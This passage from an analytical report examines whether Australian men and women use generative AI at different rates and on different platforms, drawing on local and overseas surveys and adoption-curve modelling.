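The surveys differ by about as much on weekly use. In the ANU survey, 52% of generative AI users use it at least once a week, which is 25% of all adults. Telsyte puts weekly use at 66% of its much larger user base, or about half of everyone aged 16 and over.

The ANU answers also allow a rough estimate of how many people use AI on a typical day, including those who don't use it every day. Besides the daily users, 18.9% of users use it most days, 24.3% a day or two a week, and 48.2% less than once a week. Counting "most days" as five days a week and "less than once a week" as once a fortnight, about 31% of users would use AI on a given day, or about 4.2 million of Roy Morgan's 13.6 million. The true number is probably higher, because everyone in the 13.6 million had used AI within four weeks, while the ANU users include people who tried it once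 and gave up.

Neither source splits daily users by sex, so these figures can't show whether men and women use AI equally often.

### Are men and women still nearly equal?

A survey can misstate the overall rate of AI use and still measure the gap between men and women fairly accurately. If a panel overstates use by a fifth for both sexes, a true gap of 2 points becomes 2.4. The measured gap is badly wrong only if the error is much larger for one sex than the other.

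The definition of use could change the gender gap a survey finds. Moving from the ANU rate to Roy Morgan's adds about 2 million adult users. If 55% of them were men, the gap would grow by about two points, as much as the entire male lead implied by Roy Morgan's figures. If 55% were women, a male lead of that size would disappear. ACMA found that, among people who go online with a desktop computer, 55% of men and 35% of women do so several times a day. Among those who go online with a mobile phone, the figures are 89% of men and 93% of women. A survey that counts AI built into phones might therefore find a higher share of women among users than a survey about assistants in office software.

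The surveys can't establish which sex is ahead, but they make a large gap unlikely. Roy Morgan relies mainly on face-to-face and telephone interviews and asks about AI use over four weeks, while the ANU researchers used an online panel and asked about deliberate use at any time. Their estimates of how many Australians use AI differ by nearly ten percentage points, yet neither found much difference between men and women. Because the methods differ, a flaw in one is unlikely to have produced the same result in the other.

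In March 2026, after a study of 2,000 people, Good Things Australia's *Are women getting left behind?* (2026) warned of a "worrying AI gender divide", which seems to contradict this. However, the charity's main figures concern whether people can tell AI-generated content from real content, and people who struggle to do so may still use AI every day. One in three women struggle to tell the difference, a higher rate than among men.

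The evidence for near-equality is still weaker than the number of surveys, five, suggests. Among the written reports and releases, only Roy Morgan's includes numbers from which readers can calculate separate rates for men and women, and only the ANU researchers' describes a result for gender and use. The Index's rates for men and women are on its dashboard but not in its report. All of these findings are consistent with either a male lead of two or three percentage points or no lead.

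## Why do men and women choose different platforms?

Roy Morgan published no explanation for the differences between platforms. Michele Levine says in the July release that the platforms appeal to "different types of Australians", but the release has no data on why people chose one over another. Every explanation is therefore still a hypothesis, but some predict a particular gender split, so the published figures can support or weaken them.

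### Men use more of the five platforms

Three of the five platforms lean male even though AI users overall are evenly split between men and women, because male AI users use more of the platforms on average. Adding up the five platforms' user counts for each sex and dividing by the number of AI users of that sex gives 1.66 platforms per man and 1.53 per woman.

The difference of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 in every 100 men using one extra platform. It is probably too large to be due to chance. If people typically differ from the average by about one platform, the margin of error is ±0.04, or ±0.06 with a design effect of 2.

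The same counts show where the difference comes from:

| | Share of male AI users who use it | Share of female AI users who use it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76% | 79% | −3 |
| Gemini | 42% | 32% | +10 |
| Copilot | 34% | 25% | +8 |
| Claude | 7% | 5% | +2 |
| Magic Studio | 8% | 12% | −4 |

The sum leaves out every tool outside the top five. The ten most popular AI products in Telsyte's study include Meta AI (5.6 million users), Apple Intelligence (3.9 million), Samsung's Galaxy AI (3.1 million), the chatbot Grok (2.5 million) and the video editor CapCut (2.4 million). In Telsyte's data, these products together have about half as many users as the five platforms in Roy Morgan's release. If the same ratio held among Roy Morgan's respondents, they would add about 11 million to the sum, and women would have to make up only about 54% of that for the two averages to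 be equal. This wouldn't be surprising, since Meta AI is built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. So men use more of the five leading platforms, but they may not use more AI products overall.

The averages also don't show whether the extra platforms come from many men using a second chatbot or a small group of enthusiasts using four or five.

Enthusiasm is a plausible reason. The ANU researchers found that men were more interested in new technology, and men also think they know more about it. In the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,010 adults by an Australian philanthropic organisation, 49% of men said they knew a lot or a fair amount, against 30% of women. This 19-point gap is far larger than any gap in whether people use AI. But these are self-ratings, and men and women who know the same amount may rate themselves differently. People who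 recognise more product names may also tick more of them on a list, and if so, part of the 0.13 would come from how people answer surveys.

### How much does full-time work explain?

Copilot and Claude have the highest shares of full-time workers among their users, 63% and 65%, and most full-time workers in Australia are men. This could explain why both platforms' users lean male, even if men and women have the same tastes. One way to test this is to assume that use of a platform depends only on whether a person works full-time, so that men and women with the same working status are equally likely to use it. The male share of users can then be calculated from the labour statistics.

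CEIC's *Australia Employment*, which republishes official figures, lists 6.06 million men and 3.95 million women in full-time work in March 2025, making men 60.5% of full-time workers. The Australian Government's *Status of Women Report Card 2025* similarly puts women's share at 39.6%.

We also need the male share of people who didn't work full-time. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Gender indicators*, 67.9% of men and 60.2% of women aged 15 and over had a job that month. Since 7.59 million men and 6.96 million women had jobs, the population aged 15 and over was about 11.18 million men and 11.55 million women. Subtracting the full-time workers leaves 5.12 million men and 7.60 million women, so men were 40.2% of this group.

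If a proportion *f* of a platform's users work full-time, the predicted male share is

*f* × 60.5% + (1 − *f*) × 40.2%.

| | Users who work full-time | Predicted male share | Actual male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 51% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 63% | 53.0% | 57–58% |
| Claude | 65% | 53.4% | 59.1% |

The labour figures are a year older than the AI figures, but this hardly matters because employment rates have barely changed. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force, Australia* (2026) shows that 67.4% of men and 60.2% of women had jobs in May 2026.

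For AI users as a whole, differences in full-time work alone predict almost exactly the split between men and women that Roy Morgan found. They can also account for men's slightly higher usage rate. About 54% of men and 34% of women work full-time. If that were the only factor, 59.7% of men and 56.4% of women would use AI, a gap of 3.3 points, compared with the 1.6 to 2.7 points implied by Roy Morgan's figures. So men's small lead may exist only because more of them work full-time, and a woman who works the same hours as a man may be just as likely to use AI, or slightly more likely.

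Full-time work explains the male share less well for Copilot and Claude. It moves the prediction a little under half of the way from men's share of the population, about 49%, to their actual share of users. Copilot's male share is more than four percentage points above the prediction, which is outside even the wider margin of error. Claude's is almost six points above, but its sample is so small that chance could explain the difference if the design effect were 2.

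Roy Morgan and the Bureau may define full-time work differently, which would weaken the test. Roy Morgan puts just over 40% of Australians in full-time work, while the Bureau's figures come to 44%. If Roy Morgan's definition is stricter, its full-time workers may include a higher share of men. But even if 63% of them were men, the prediction for Copilot would rise only to about 54%.

Education weakens the explanation further. Copilot's and Claude's users have high incomes, so many of them probably have degrees, and men make up a smaller share of full-time workers among graduates than overall. The Australian Bureau of Statistics reports that 72.0% of men and 53.7% of women with at least a bachelor's degree worked full-time in 2025. If equal numbers of men and women had degrees, men would be 57% of graduates in full-time work. Applied to graduates alone, the same formula predicts that about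 50% of each platform's users are men. Even this is too high, because more women than men have degrees, so something else must explain why these platforms have more male users than female ones.

### Copilot and the workplace

Microsoft sells Copilot to employers as an addition to their office software, so many people use it because their employer bought it, not because they chose it. This would explain its unusual age pattern. In Roy Morgan's June release, people aged 35 to 49 were more than twice as likely to use Copilot as those aged 18 to 24, while Gemini and ChatGPT were almost as popular in the younger group as in the older one. Young adults aren't avoiding AI, but many of them study, or work in shops and restaurants, where they have little use for Word and Excel.

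Copilot use was slightly higher among people aged 14 to 17 (13%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (11%). That would make sense if schools were giving pupils Microsoft accounts. However, only about 800 respondents were that young, and a two-point difference could easily be chance.

Supply through employers can explain why 57% of Copilot's users are men only if the jobs that come with Copilot are more male than jobs in general. Men hold 52% of all Australian jobs, so if employers gave Copilot to every worker, only 52% of its users would be men. The jobs that come with it could be more male, because four in five Australians work in an occupation that either men or women dominate, according to the Australian Government's *2026 Status of Women Report Card* (2026). An employer that pays for each user might start with managers, engineers and finance staff, and leave out nurses and carers, who spend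 little of their day at a desk. But women hold most clerical jobs, which involve using Microsoft's programs all day. Without figures on who receives Copilot at work, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

A competing explanation is that men use desktop computers more often, and Copilot is also built into Windows. ACMA's figures show that, among people who use desktops, men go online with them more often than women do. If equal numbers of men and women use desktops, about 61% of the people who go online with one several times a day are men, which is close to Copilot's male share of 57–58%. The same calculation for mobile phones gives 49%, which is ChatGPT's male share. These matches may be coincidences, and men may use desktops more partly because of their jobs. The age pattern doesn't show which explanation is right, because young adults would also use Copilot less if they did most things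 on their phones.

Comparing men and women in the same occupation would help explain why men lean toward Copilot. If male and female accountants used it equally often, the difference would come from the jobs men and women hold. If male accountants still used it more, employers would be a poor explanation.

### Claude and software work

Claude has a reputation as a programmer's tool, and most programmers are men. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that use of it worldwide remained concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding (Anthropic, 2026).

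Computing makes up a smaller share of Claude's use in Australia than globally. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) analyses conversations from February 2026, the middle of the quarter Roy Morgan surveyed. Computing and mathematics were still the largest category of tasks, but their share was eight percentage points below the global level. General coding assistance made up 13.5% of Australian conversations, against 16.8% globally. Workplace correspondence, business documents, financial guidance, health and personal organisation had larger shares in Australia than globally. Work accounted for 46% of Australian conversations, coursework for 7% and personal use for 47%.

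Could so little coding still matter? Suppose that coders make up 13.5% of Claude's Australian users, that four in five of them are men (a guess), and that the remaining users have the 53.4% male share that full-time work predicts. Then the male share is

13.5% × 80% + 86.5% × 53.4% = 57.0%.

This is two points below the actual 59.1%, well within Claude's margin of error, so coding and full-time work together could account for most of the lean. But the calculation overstates their combined effect, because most coders also work full-time and are partly counted twice. It may also overstate the number of coders, because Anthropic counts conversations and Roy Morgan counts people. A programmer who starts 20 conversations a day counts as much in Anthropic's data as 20 people who each start one. Or it may understate the number, because the conversations come from Claude's website and app, and programmers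 often use Claude through other software.

Differences between states help narrow down which jobs matter. Relative to their working-age populations, New South Wales and Victoria use Claude about 20% more than the country as a whole, while Western Australia uses it 32% less. Western Australia has the highest economic output per head of any state, much of it from mining, which employs mostly men. If Claude use simply followed men's jobs or economic output, it should be high there. Anthropic attributes the pattern to New South Wales and Victoria having more people in finance, professional services and technology. This fits a product for desk work, some of which is done mostly by men, though a comparison of eight states and territories is weak evidence.

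Employers may also influence the use of Claude, which is lower than expected in the Australian Capital Territory, where incomes are above average and a large share of people work for the government. Anthropic suggests that barriers to adoption in the public sector may be the reason. If so, the platform a public servant uses depends partly on what their department permits.

Anthropic breaks down Australian conversations with Claude by purpose, task and state, but not by the user's sex. Its data therefore can't show whether women use Claude for different things from men, or whether most of the people who ask it for code are men.

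### Gemini, which has no obvious link to work

Gemini is the hardest of the male-leaning platforms to explain by jobs. For full-time work alone to produce its 57% male share, about 83% of its users would have to work full-time. Roy Morgan didn't publish the actual figure, but it singles out Copilot and Claude for having more than 60% of their users in full-time work. Gemini's users also have the lowest median income of the five platforms. Apart from their sex, they look much like AI users generally, and the same share of them, about 21%, are students.

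Google supplies Gemini with Android phones, so phones could help explain why Gemini's users are mostly men if more men than women own an Android. But the difference in ownership would have to be large. If half of Australians had an Android phone, half had an iPhone, and only Android owners used Gemini, about 58% of men and 42% of women would need to own an Android phone for Gemini's users to be 57% male. People also use Gemini on iPhones and computers, so the difference would have to be even bigger. Google accounts seem a weaker explanation, since anybody with a Gmail address has one, and it is hard to see why that would favour men so heavily.

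Roy Morgan's decision not to count the AI in Google Search as Gemini may contribute to the difference. Most men and women who search the web will eventually see AI answers, but opening Gemini itself takes some curiosity about the product. If men are more curious about AI products, excluding search raises the share of men among the people counted as Gemini users. Separate survey questions about Gemini and AI answers in search could check this.

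### One explanation for three platforms

Men make up 57% of Gemini's users, 57–58% of Copilot's and 59% of Claude's. The true shares could be the same, since the combined male share of 57.4% is within the margin of error for each platform. Yet Copilot's and Claude's users earn far more than Gemini's, which suggests that they do different work. If jobs were the main reason men and women choose different platforms, Gemini should lean less towards men than the other two, but there is no clear sign that it does.

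A simpler explanation is that men are more likely to try another chatbot once they have one. ChatGPT is most users' first choice and has an even split, while the three rivals attract people who want to compare chatbots or who like new software. That would produce a similar lean towards men on all three, with office licences and coding adding a point or two for Copilot and Claude. Similar shares don't prove this explanation, because three separate causes could happen to produce them. Roy Morgan has data on the overlap between platforms, which would be better evidence, but didn't publish it. If the explanation is right, people who use only Gemini should be fairly evenly split between men and women, and those who use it alongside ChatGPT should be mostly men.

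It also implies that the male lean should shrink as a platform becomes more mainstream. This seems to have happened with ChatGPT, whose users in the early months had mostly masculine first names, according to a study by OpenAI. Claude could be the next test because it is growing fast in Australia. In February 2026, Australians used it about four times as much as the size of their working-age population would predict. By July, the figure in Anthropic's latest index was more than six times, the highest in the world (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Claude's male share should already be below 59% if the newcomers are less technical than the early users, but it may have risen if they are mostly software developers.

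### Magic Studio and the people who already use Canva

Men make up only 40% of Magic Studio's users. If men were simply keener than women to try new AI products, they would be a majority there too.

Working hours don't explain it either. The formula for full-time work predicts a male share of 40.2% for a platform with no full-time workers, and Magic Studio's male share is already that low. Part-time work comes closer to explaining it, because women are two-thirds of part-time workers. But even if only a fifth of Magic Studio's users worked full-time, seven in ten would have to work part-time to bring the male share down to 40%, which is hard to believe of a tool that students and small businesses also use.

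Teaching probably contributes to Magic Studio's 60% female share. Canva gives its software free to schoolteachers and their pupils, and roughly three in four teachers are women. But if the other users were evenly split, teachers would have to make up about 40% of users to produce that share. That would be around 550,000 teachers, more than Australian schools employ. Marketing and social media work, where many women use Canva for posts and leaflets, could account for some of the rest.

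Women's lean toward Magic Studio may have less to do with jobs than with an interest in making things. According to the Australian Government's 2025 report card, 39% of women and 25% of men take part in cultural activities such as visual arts, music, dance and craft. Women therefore make up about 62% of participants, close to their 60% share of Magic Studio's users. The similarity is suggestive at most, because dancing and playing music have little to do with designing a poster.

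All of these explanations concern Canva more than AI. Magic Studio is part of software that people mostly open to design something, and many of its users probably came across the AI tools while using it. If women also make up about 60% of the Canva users who never use the AI tools, then Magic Studio's gender split reflects Canva's overall user base.

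## Did men use AI more in earlier years, and has the gap closed elsewhere?

In 2023 and 2024 nearly every study found that men used generative AI more than women, often by more than ten percentage points. The gap has since almost disappeared in the United States. In the European Union men were still five points ahead in 2025. One large review of studies worldwide found that the gap had stopped narrowing.

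### Two studies from the early years

The most detailed early survey took place in Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) covers workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save time, including accountants, journalists, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 100,000 of these workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 18,000 gave complete answers between November 2023 and January 2024. The researchers then linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings, education and work history.

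By then 41% of the workers had used ChatGPT for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If each occupation were half men and half women, about 49% of men and 33% of women would have used it. Humlum and Vestergaard struggled to find any other technology with a similar gender gap.

Allowing for differences in age, experience, earnings and wealth only reduced the gap to 14 points, and comparing people who did similar tasks in the same workplace reduced it to 12. Roy Morgan's Copilot figures don't include this last comparison. In Denmark, at least, different jobs weren't the only reason men used ChatGPT more. Men and women also gave almost the same estimate of how many tasks it could speed up, so women weren't more pessimistic about the tool.

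Only 18% of the people invited took part, and those who like new technology may have been more likely to answer. The researchers tested for this by offering randomly chosen people different rewards for taking part, and their findings still held. A more important limit is that the results date from ChatGPT's first year. Humlum described them as short-run effects that could narrow or widen later, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*.

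In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) combined other researchers' studies to look for the same pattern worldwide. One version of the paper covers 18 studies and more than 140,000 people, and another covers 16 studies and 100,000 people in 26 countries. According to Time, women used generative AI less than men in 15 of those 16 studies. The exception was a study of technology workers in a handful of countries, which found that women were slightly more likely than men to use it at work more than once a week.

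To check whether unequal access explained the gap, Otis and colleagues looked at studies that had offered the tools to men and women alike. The gap remained, including in a study in Kenya that eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* describes. The researchers concluded that equal access might shrink the gap but probably wouldn't close it.

eWeek reports that across 12 of the studies, women had 22% lower odds of using generative AI than men. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so the difference in usage rates is smaller than 22%. If 50 in 100 men use AI, their odds are 1. Odds 22% lower are 0.78, which works out at 44 in 100 women. Women are then 12% less likely than men to use AI, a gap of six percentage points. If only 10 in 100 men use it, 22% lower odds means 8 in 100 women do, a gap of two points.

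Danish women's odds were about half of men's. The Australian gap was much smaller, as Roy Morgan's figures for early 2026 imply that women's odds were only 6% to 11% lower than men's.

### What first names show about ChatGPT's users

OpenAI can count its users without a survey, but it has to infer their sex. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues inferred it from first names in *How People Use ChatGPT*, their study of ChatGPT's growth up to July 2025. They checked the names against several data sets, including the US Social Security Administration's annual ranking of popular baby names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). They classified each name as typically masculine, typically feminine or indeterminate.

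About 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically masculine names in early 2023, a few months after its launch. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share at 63% in January 2024 and 48% by July 2025, excluding people whose names fit neither group.

The January 2024 figure implies about 1.7 male ChatGPT users for every female user. The Danish survey, which finished that month, implies about 1.5 among the workers it covered. The two estimates come from very different methods, so their rough agreement makes both more believable.

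Names are still a crude guide to gender. Andrea is usually a woman in Germany and a man in Italy, and an American list of baby names is a poor reference for much of the world. One person can also have two accounts, a couple can share one, and a user can enter a nickname or the name of a business. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) warns that the method can indicate broad trends but doesn't measure use by gender accurately.

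If these errors are random, they can't have turned a male majority into a female one, because random errors pull every result towards 50%. They would have hidden part of the early imbalance. For example, if the method put 10% of masculine names in the feminine group and 10% of feminine names in the masculine group, a measured female share of 37% would correspond to a true share of 34%, and a measured 52% to a true 52.5%.

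A change in who uses ChatGPT is a more serious problem. Chatterji and colleagues found that use grew faster in lower-income countries. If the name lists work badly there, the growing number of mistakes would push the result towards 50% even if the real balance of men and women stayed the same. Leaving out the indeterminate names could also skew the result. If a third of users had such names and 60% of those users were men, women would make up 48% of all users, not 52%.

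*What ChatGPT Users Want* explains that the study sampled messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so the figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT through an employer's business subscription. If those people are mostly men, the full user base is more male than the study suggests. The data therefore support rough equality by mid-2025 better than they support a female lead. Surveys from early 2026 also suggest rough equality in both Australia and the United States.

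### The United States

In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 39% of American men and 28% of American women had used an AI chatbot. Its report *The gender gap in AI* (2026) put the rates at 50% and 47% in February 2026, based on a survey of 5,119 adults. Women's use had risen by 19 percentage points and men's by 11.

If half of the respondents were women, the margin of error on the remaining three-point gap would be ±2.7 points, or about ±3.4 with a design effect of 1.5. Pew treats the two rates as equal, which seems fair, though the data are just as consistent with a small male lead. In a short October article for Pew, *The Gender Gap in AI*, Park (2026) again wrote that men and women use chatbots at similar rates, but that men use them more often.

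Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. A man who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. If more men than women had done that, the new wording alone would have narrowed the measured gap. This could explain some of the eight-point fall, but probably not most of it.

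Pew also asked about individual chatbots, and the answers look remarkably like Roy Morgan's:

| | American men | American women | US gap (points) | Australian gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini | 29% | 20% | +9 | +6.7 |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% | +9 | about +6 |
| Claude | 9% | 4% | +5 | +1.3 |

The last column repeats the gaps calculated from Roy Morgan's data. Two countries with different employers and school systems have the same even split on ChatGPT and the same male lean on its three rivals, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to Australia.

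The American figures suggest that women don't make up for their lower use of Gemini and Copilot with chatbots outside Australia's top five. Pew found that 15% of women and 13% of men use Meta AI, but 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok. Across all seven chatbots on Pew's list, American men who use chatbots seem to use more of them, about 2.6 each compared with 2.2 for women. Pew didn't ask about Canva or other design tools, and including them would probably reduce the difference.

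### The European Union and Britain

A gap remains in the European Union. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from the EU statistics office Eurostat, reports that 35% of men and 30% of women aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. Eurostat calls this difference slight. The difference by age was much larger, with 64% of people aged 16 to 24 having used it, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Men used AI more than women in 21 EU countries, according to Euronews (2026).

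Most of those interviews took place in the second quarter of 2025, so the figures were more than a year old by late 2026. Eurostat first asked about AI in that survey, so it has no earlier rates for comparison. It doesn't plan to update its article until April 2027.

The European gap at work is similar, at 4.1 points across 35 countries, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026). The gap widens when comparing men and women with the same education and experience. A gap also remains between men and women in the same broad occupation, as it did in Denmark. The researchers suggest that women may only have started later and may not stay behind, because another study found much smaller differences by late 2025.

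Britain had one of the widest gaps. In 2024, 50% of men and 33% of women there had used a generative AI tool in the past year, according to *Digital differences between men and women revealed* (2024), by the communications regulator Ofcom. Women spent 33 minutes a day more online than men, but they were more likely to say they didn't know what generative AI was (29% against 19%).

AI use in Britain has since grown a lot. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports, from a survey of 7,533 people, that 54% of adults used AI tools in autumn 2025. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives a later Ofcom figure of 64% for chatbot use in the past six months. Ofcom's 2026 release has no separate rates for men and women, so it doesn't show how much of the 17-point gap remains.

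If women's odds of using AI had stayed at half of men's, an overall rate of 54% would mean that about 63% of British men and 45% of women used it in autumn 2025. If the gap had closed completely, women's rate would have risen from 33% to 54% in little more than a year, faster than in the United States, where it rose 19 points in about two years. It seems more likely that the gap narrowed but did not close, though Ofcom's questions changed too much for a firm conclusion.

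| | What counts as use | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Women's odds ÷ men's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 (Ofcom) | Generative AI in the past year | 50% | 33% | 17 | 0.49 |
| United States, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | A chatbot, ever | 39% | 28% | 11 | 0.61 |
| European Union, 2025 (Eurostat) | Generative AI in the past three months | 35% | 30% | 5 | 0.80 |
| United States, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | A chatbot, "ever use" | 50% | 47% | 3 | 0.89 |
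| Australia, 2026 (Roy Morgan) | An AI tool in an average four weeks | 59% | 57% | 1.6–2.7 | 0.90–0.94 |

### Do gaps close by themselves?

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then use grows quickly and levels off when most people who want the technology have it. If men start earlier and women follow the same curve later, the gap will eventually close on its own. On this view, the large gaps of 2024 existed only because men started earlier.

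The standard formula for such a curve is

usage rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *t* is the date in years, *m* is the date when half of the group uses the technology, and *k* sets the speed. The odds of use are then e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). For women who follow the same curve *d* years later, the odds are always e^(−*kd*) times men's. This gives a simple test. The gap in percentage points will grow and shrink as the technology spreads, but the ratio of women's odds to men's should never change.

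Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) supplies a realistic speed. The share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 23% in 2024 to 44% in 2026, which means that the odds grew by about 62% a year (*k* = 0.48). If women were exactly one year behind men on that curve, their odds would always be 0.62 times men's:

| Men who use it | Women who use it | Gap (points) |
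|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 |
| 25% | 17% | 8 |
| 50% | 38% | 12 |
| 75% | 65% | 10 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 |

The gap triples between the first row and the third, even though women are never more than a year behind. It is widest when about half of the whole population uses the technology. So a gap that grows early on or shrinks near the end doesn't prove that women are losing ground or catching up.

Australia is near the middle of the adoption curve, where a delay is easiest to see. With 58% of people using AI, a one-year delay at the American speed would produce a gap of about 12 points. Roy Morgan's figures imply a gap of 1.6 to 2.7 points, which corresponds to a delay of between seven weeks and three months. At the slower pace in auDA's surveys, where use rose from 56% to 61% in a year, the delay would be four to six and a half months.

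The American figures are better evidence, because Pew has rates for both years. In 2024 women's odds of having used chatbots were 0.61 times men's, equivalent to a delay of about a year. If that delay had continued, 38% of women would have used chatbots in 2026, when men reached 50%, but Pew found that 47% had. The odds ratio rose to 0.89 and the delay fell to about three months, so women must have been gaining on men rather than following at a fixed delay.

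This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. If men's use rose steadily from 39% to 50% over the two years, it passed 47% six or seven months before the 2026 survey, so women were about that far behind men. For women to have been no further behind in 2024, men's use would have had to rise from 28% to 39% in six or seven months, a rate of about 20 points a year. In Pew's annual figures, ChatGPT use never grew by more than 11 points in a year.

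The formula assumes that everyone will eventually use AI. If men's use had instead stopped at about 60%, women could close the gap without adopting AI any faster, by reaching the same level later. Australian surveys show little sign of such a ceiling. Use was still growing in 2026, and about three-quarters of people aged 25 to 34 already used AI.

The share of people who use AI doesn't determine the gap by itself either. Overall use was 33% in both the United States in 2024 and the European Union in 2025, yet the American gap was more than twice as large. Pew asked about any past use, while Eurostat asked only about the last three months, but the comparison suggests that the date matters as well as the number of users. Chatbots were far more familiar by 2025, and people who started then may have been more evenly divided between men and women. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, gave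 Axios a similar explanation, saying the key was to reach people beyond the early adopters.

### Evidence that the gap has stalled

A follow-up to the work of Otis and colleagues provides the strongest reason to doubt that gaps close by themselves. Three of the same researchers, Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In the studies that covered both sexes, which included about 319,000 people, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, according to Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*. The gap had narrowed over time but stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

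These percentages are relative gaps, which show how much higher men's rate is than women's. Men's 47.8% is 22% higher than women's 39.3%. The earlier paper's 22% measures something else, so the matching figures don't show that the gap stayed the same. Expressed as odds, the newer figure is larger, with women's odds 29% lower than men's. The newer average also combines early and recent studies, so it doesn't describe the gap in 2026.

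A relative gap of 16% is close to the European Union's (17%) and well above those of the United States (6%) and Australia (3% to 5%). These results don't necessarily conflict. Wealthy English-speaking countries may have narrowed the gap more than average, or the national surveys may cover a broader public than many of the 76 sources, some of which presumably studied particular groups such as students or workers.

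If the relative gap stayed the same while AI use kept growing, women would be falling further behind men in time. If women followed men at a fixed delay, the relative gap would shrink steadily as AI spread. In the example with a one-year delay, men's rate is 56% higher than women's when a tenth of men use AI, 31% higher when half do, and only 6% higher when nine in ten do. This reasoning applies to one population followed over time, though. A review that keeps adding studies from new countries could find a constant gap even if the gap was closing in each country.

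Cranney, Delecourt and Koning argue that the gap shrinks as people become familiar with AI, but that obstacles in institutions, workplaces and society will keep it from closing on its own. The Danish survey supports the point about obstacles. Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly chosen workers how much time ChatGPT could save them, and this didn't change how much they used it. The workers named employers' restrictions and a need for training as the main barriers, which familiarity with ChatGPT doesn't remove. In the American figures, the gap in whether people use AI at all nearly closed within two years, but the figures don't show why, or that other countries will follow.

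### Was there ever a large gap in Australia?

Roy Morgan's releases cover a single quarter, so they can't show whether Australian women caught up with men. The earliest Australian result by sex, the Australian National University's finding of no association between sex and AI use, dates only from October 2025. By then the American gap was probably already small.

If the gap between men and women in Australia had been as large as the American one in 2024 and had not narrowed since, about 64% of men and 52% of women would have used AI in early 2026. Roy Morgan's figures rule that out. Either Australian women caught up within about two years, or they were never as far behind as American women. Catching up seems more likely because studies from many other countries found that men were ahead in the early years, but this is an inference from foreign data.

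The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's dashboard has data going back to 2024, which could help to settle whether Australia had a large gap that has since closed. If men led by ten points or more in those data, Australian women caught up quickly. If men led by only two or three points, Australia never had much of a gap to close.

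## Do men and women use AI equally often, for the same things and with the same trust?

Even if equal numbers of men and women use AI, one group can use it more often, because Roy Morgan's four-week measure counts light and heavy users the same. Suppose half of male users use AI daily and half weekly, while 35% of female users use it daily and the rest weekly. Over four weeks, the men would use AI on 16 days on average and the women on about 12. With equal numbers of male and female users, men would account for 56% of all days of use.

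The main Australian surveys have published how often people use AI overall, and sometimes by age, but not by sex. Men's and women's attitudes to AI are much better documented, and they differ a lot.

### How often men and women use AI

The Minderoo Foundation's January 2026 poll, published in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), found that 58% of Australians used AI and that 41% of those users did so daily. Daily users therefore made up about 24% of all adults, almost the same as Telsyte's 23%. Daily use was most common among users aged 30 to 44 (45%) and least common among those aged 60 and over (25%).

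Men may use AI more often than women, but the evidence is indirect and weak. Telsyte found that more than one in five AI users use five or more services, and that the share nearly doubles among daily users. Men use slightly more of Roy Morgan's five leading platforms than women do, which is consistent with more frequent use, but they may not use more AI products overall.

Foreign surveys mostly find that men use AI more than women, as Pew found in the United States. Lean In, an American organisation that campaigns for women at work, reports in *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit* that 33% of men and 27% of women use AI daily or constantly in their jobs. In Canada, 68% of men and 61% of women had used AI in the past year, according to a press release from the networking platform Monday Girl that AI Spectrum India published as *Nearly half of women concerned about backlash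 from AI use at work*.

A survey of graduates and entry-level workers in 17 countries found a much larger gap, with 81.3% of the men and 58.8% of the women using AI at work, according to Human Resources Online. It attributes most of the difference to the higher share of women in skilled trades, where few people use AI. Among the survey's technology workers, men and women used AI at nearly equal rates. The survey is a poor guide to Australia, where men dominate the trades.

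Age could matter too. In a study of young Australians described in a Medianet release (2025), 90% of Gen Z had used generative AI, with no difference between men and women. But the study measured whether they had ever used it. Because most had, any remaining differences are likely to be in how much they use it.

### Where "52% of women" comes from

One Australian figure shows the opposite pattern. Creative Brands' *The AI trust gap*, an article in a marketing magazine, reports that 52% of women use AI weekly, compared with 42% of men. If this covered all uses of AI, women would clearly be the more frequent users.

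The figure comes from *What Consumers Expect from Brands in the Age of AI*, a white paper by the Australian media agency Bench Media. Mediaweek's *Australians embrace generative AI in shopping, but demand transparency* lists the same findings in the same words, so the two articles count as one source. The findings listed beside the gender figure cover how many people use AI daily to decide what to buy and how many trust it for product research. The line about men and women refers only to "weekly use", which most likely means weekly use for researching purchases.

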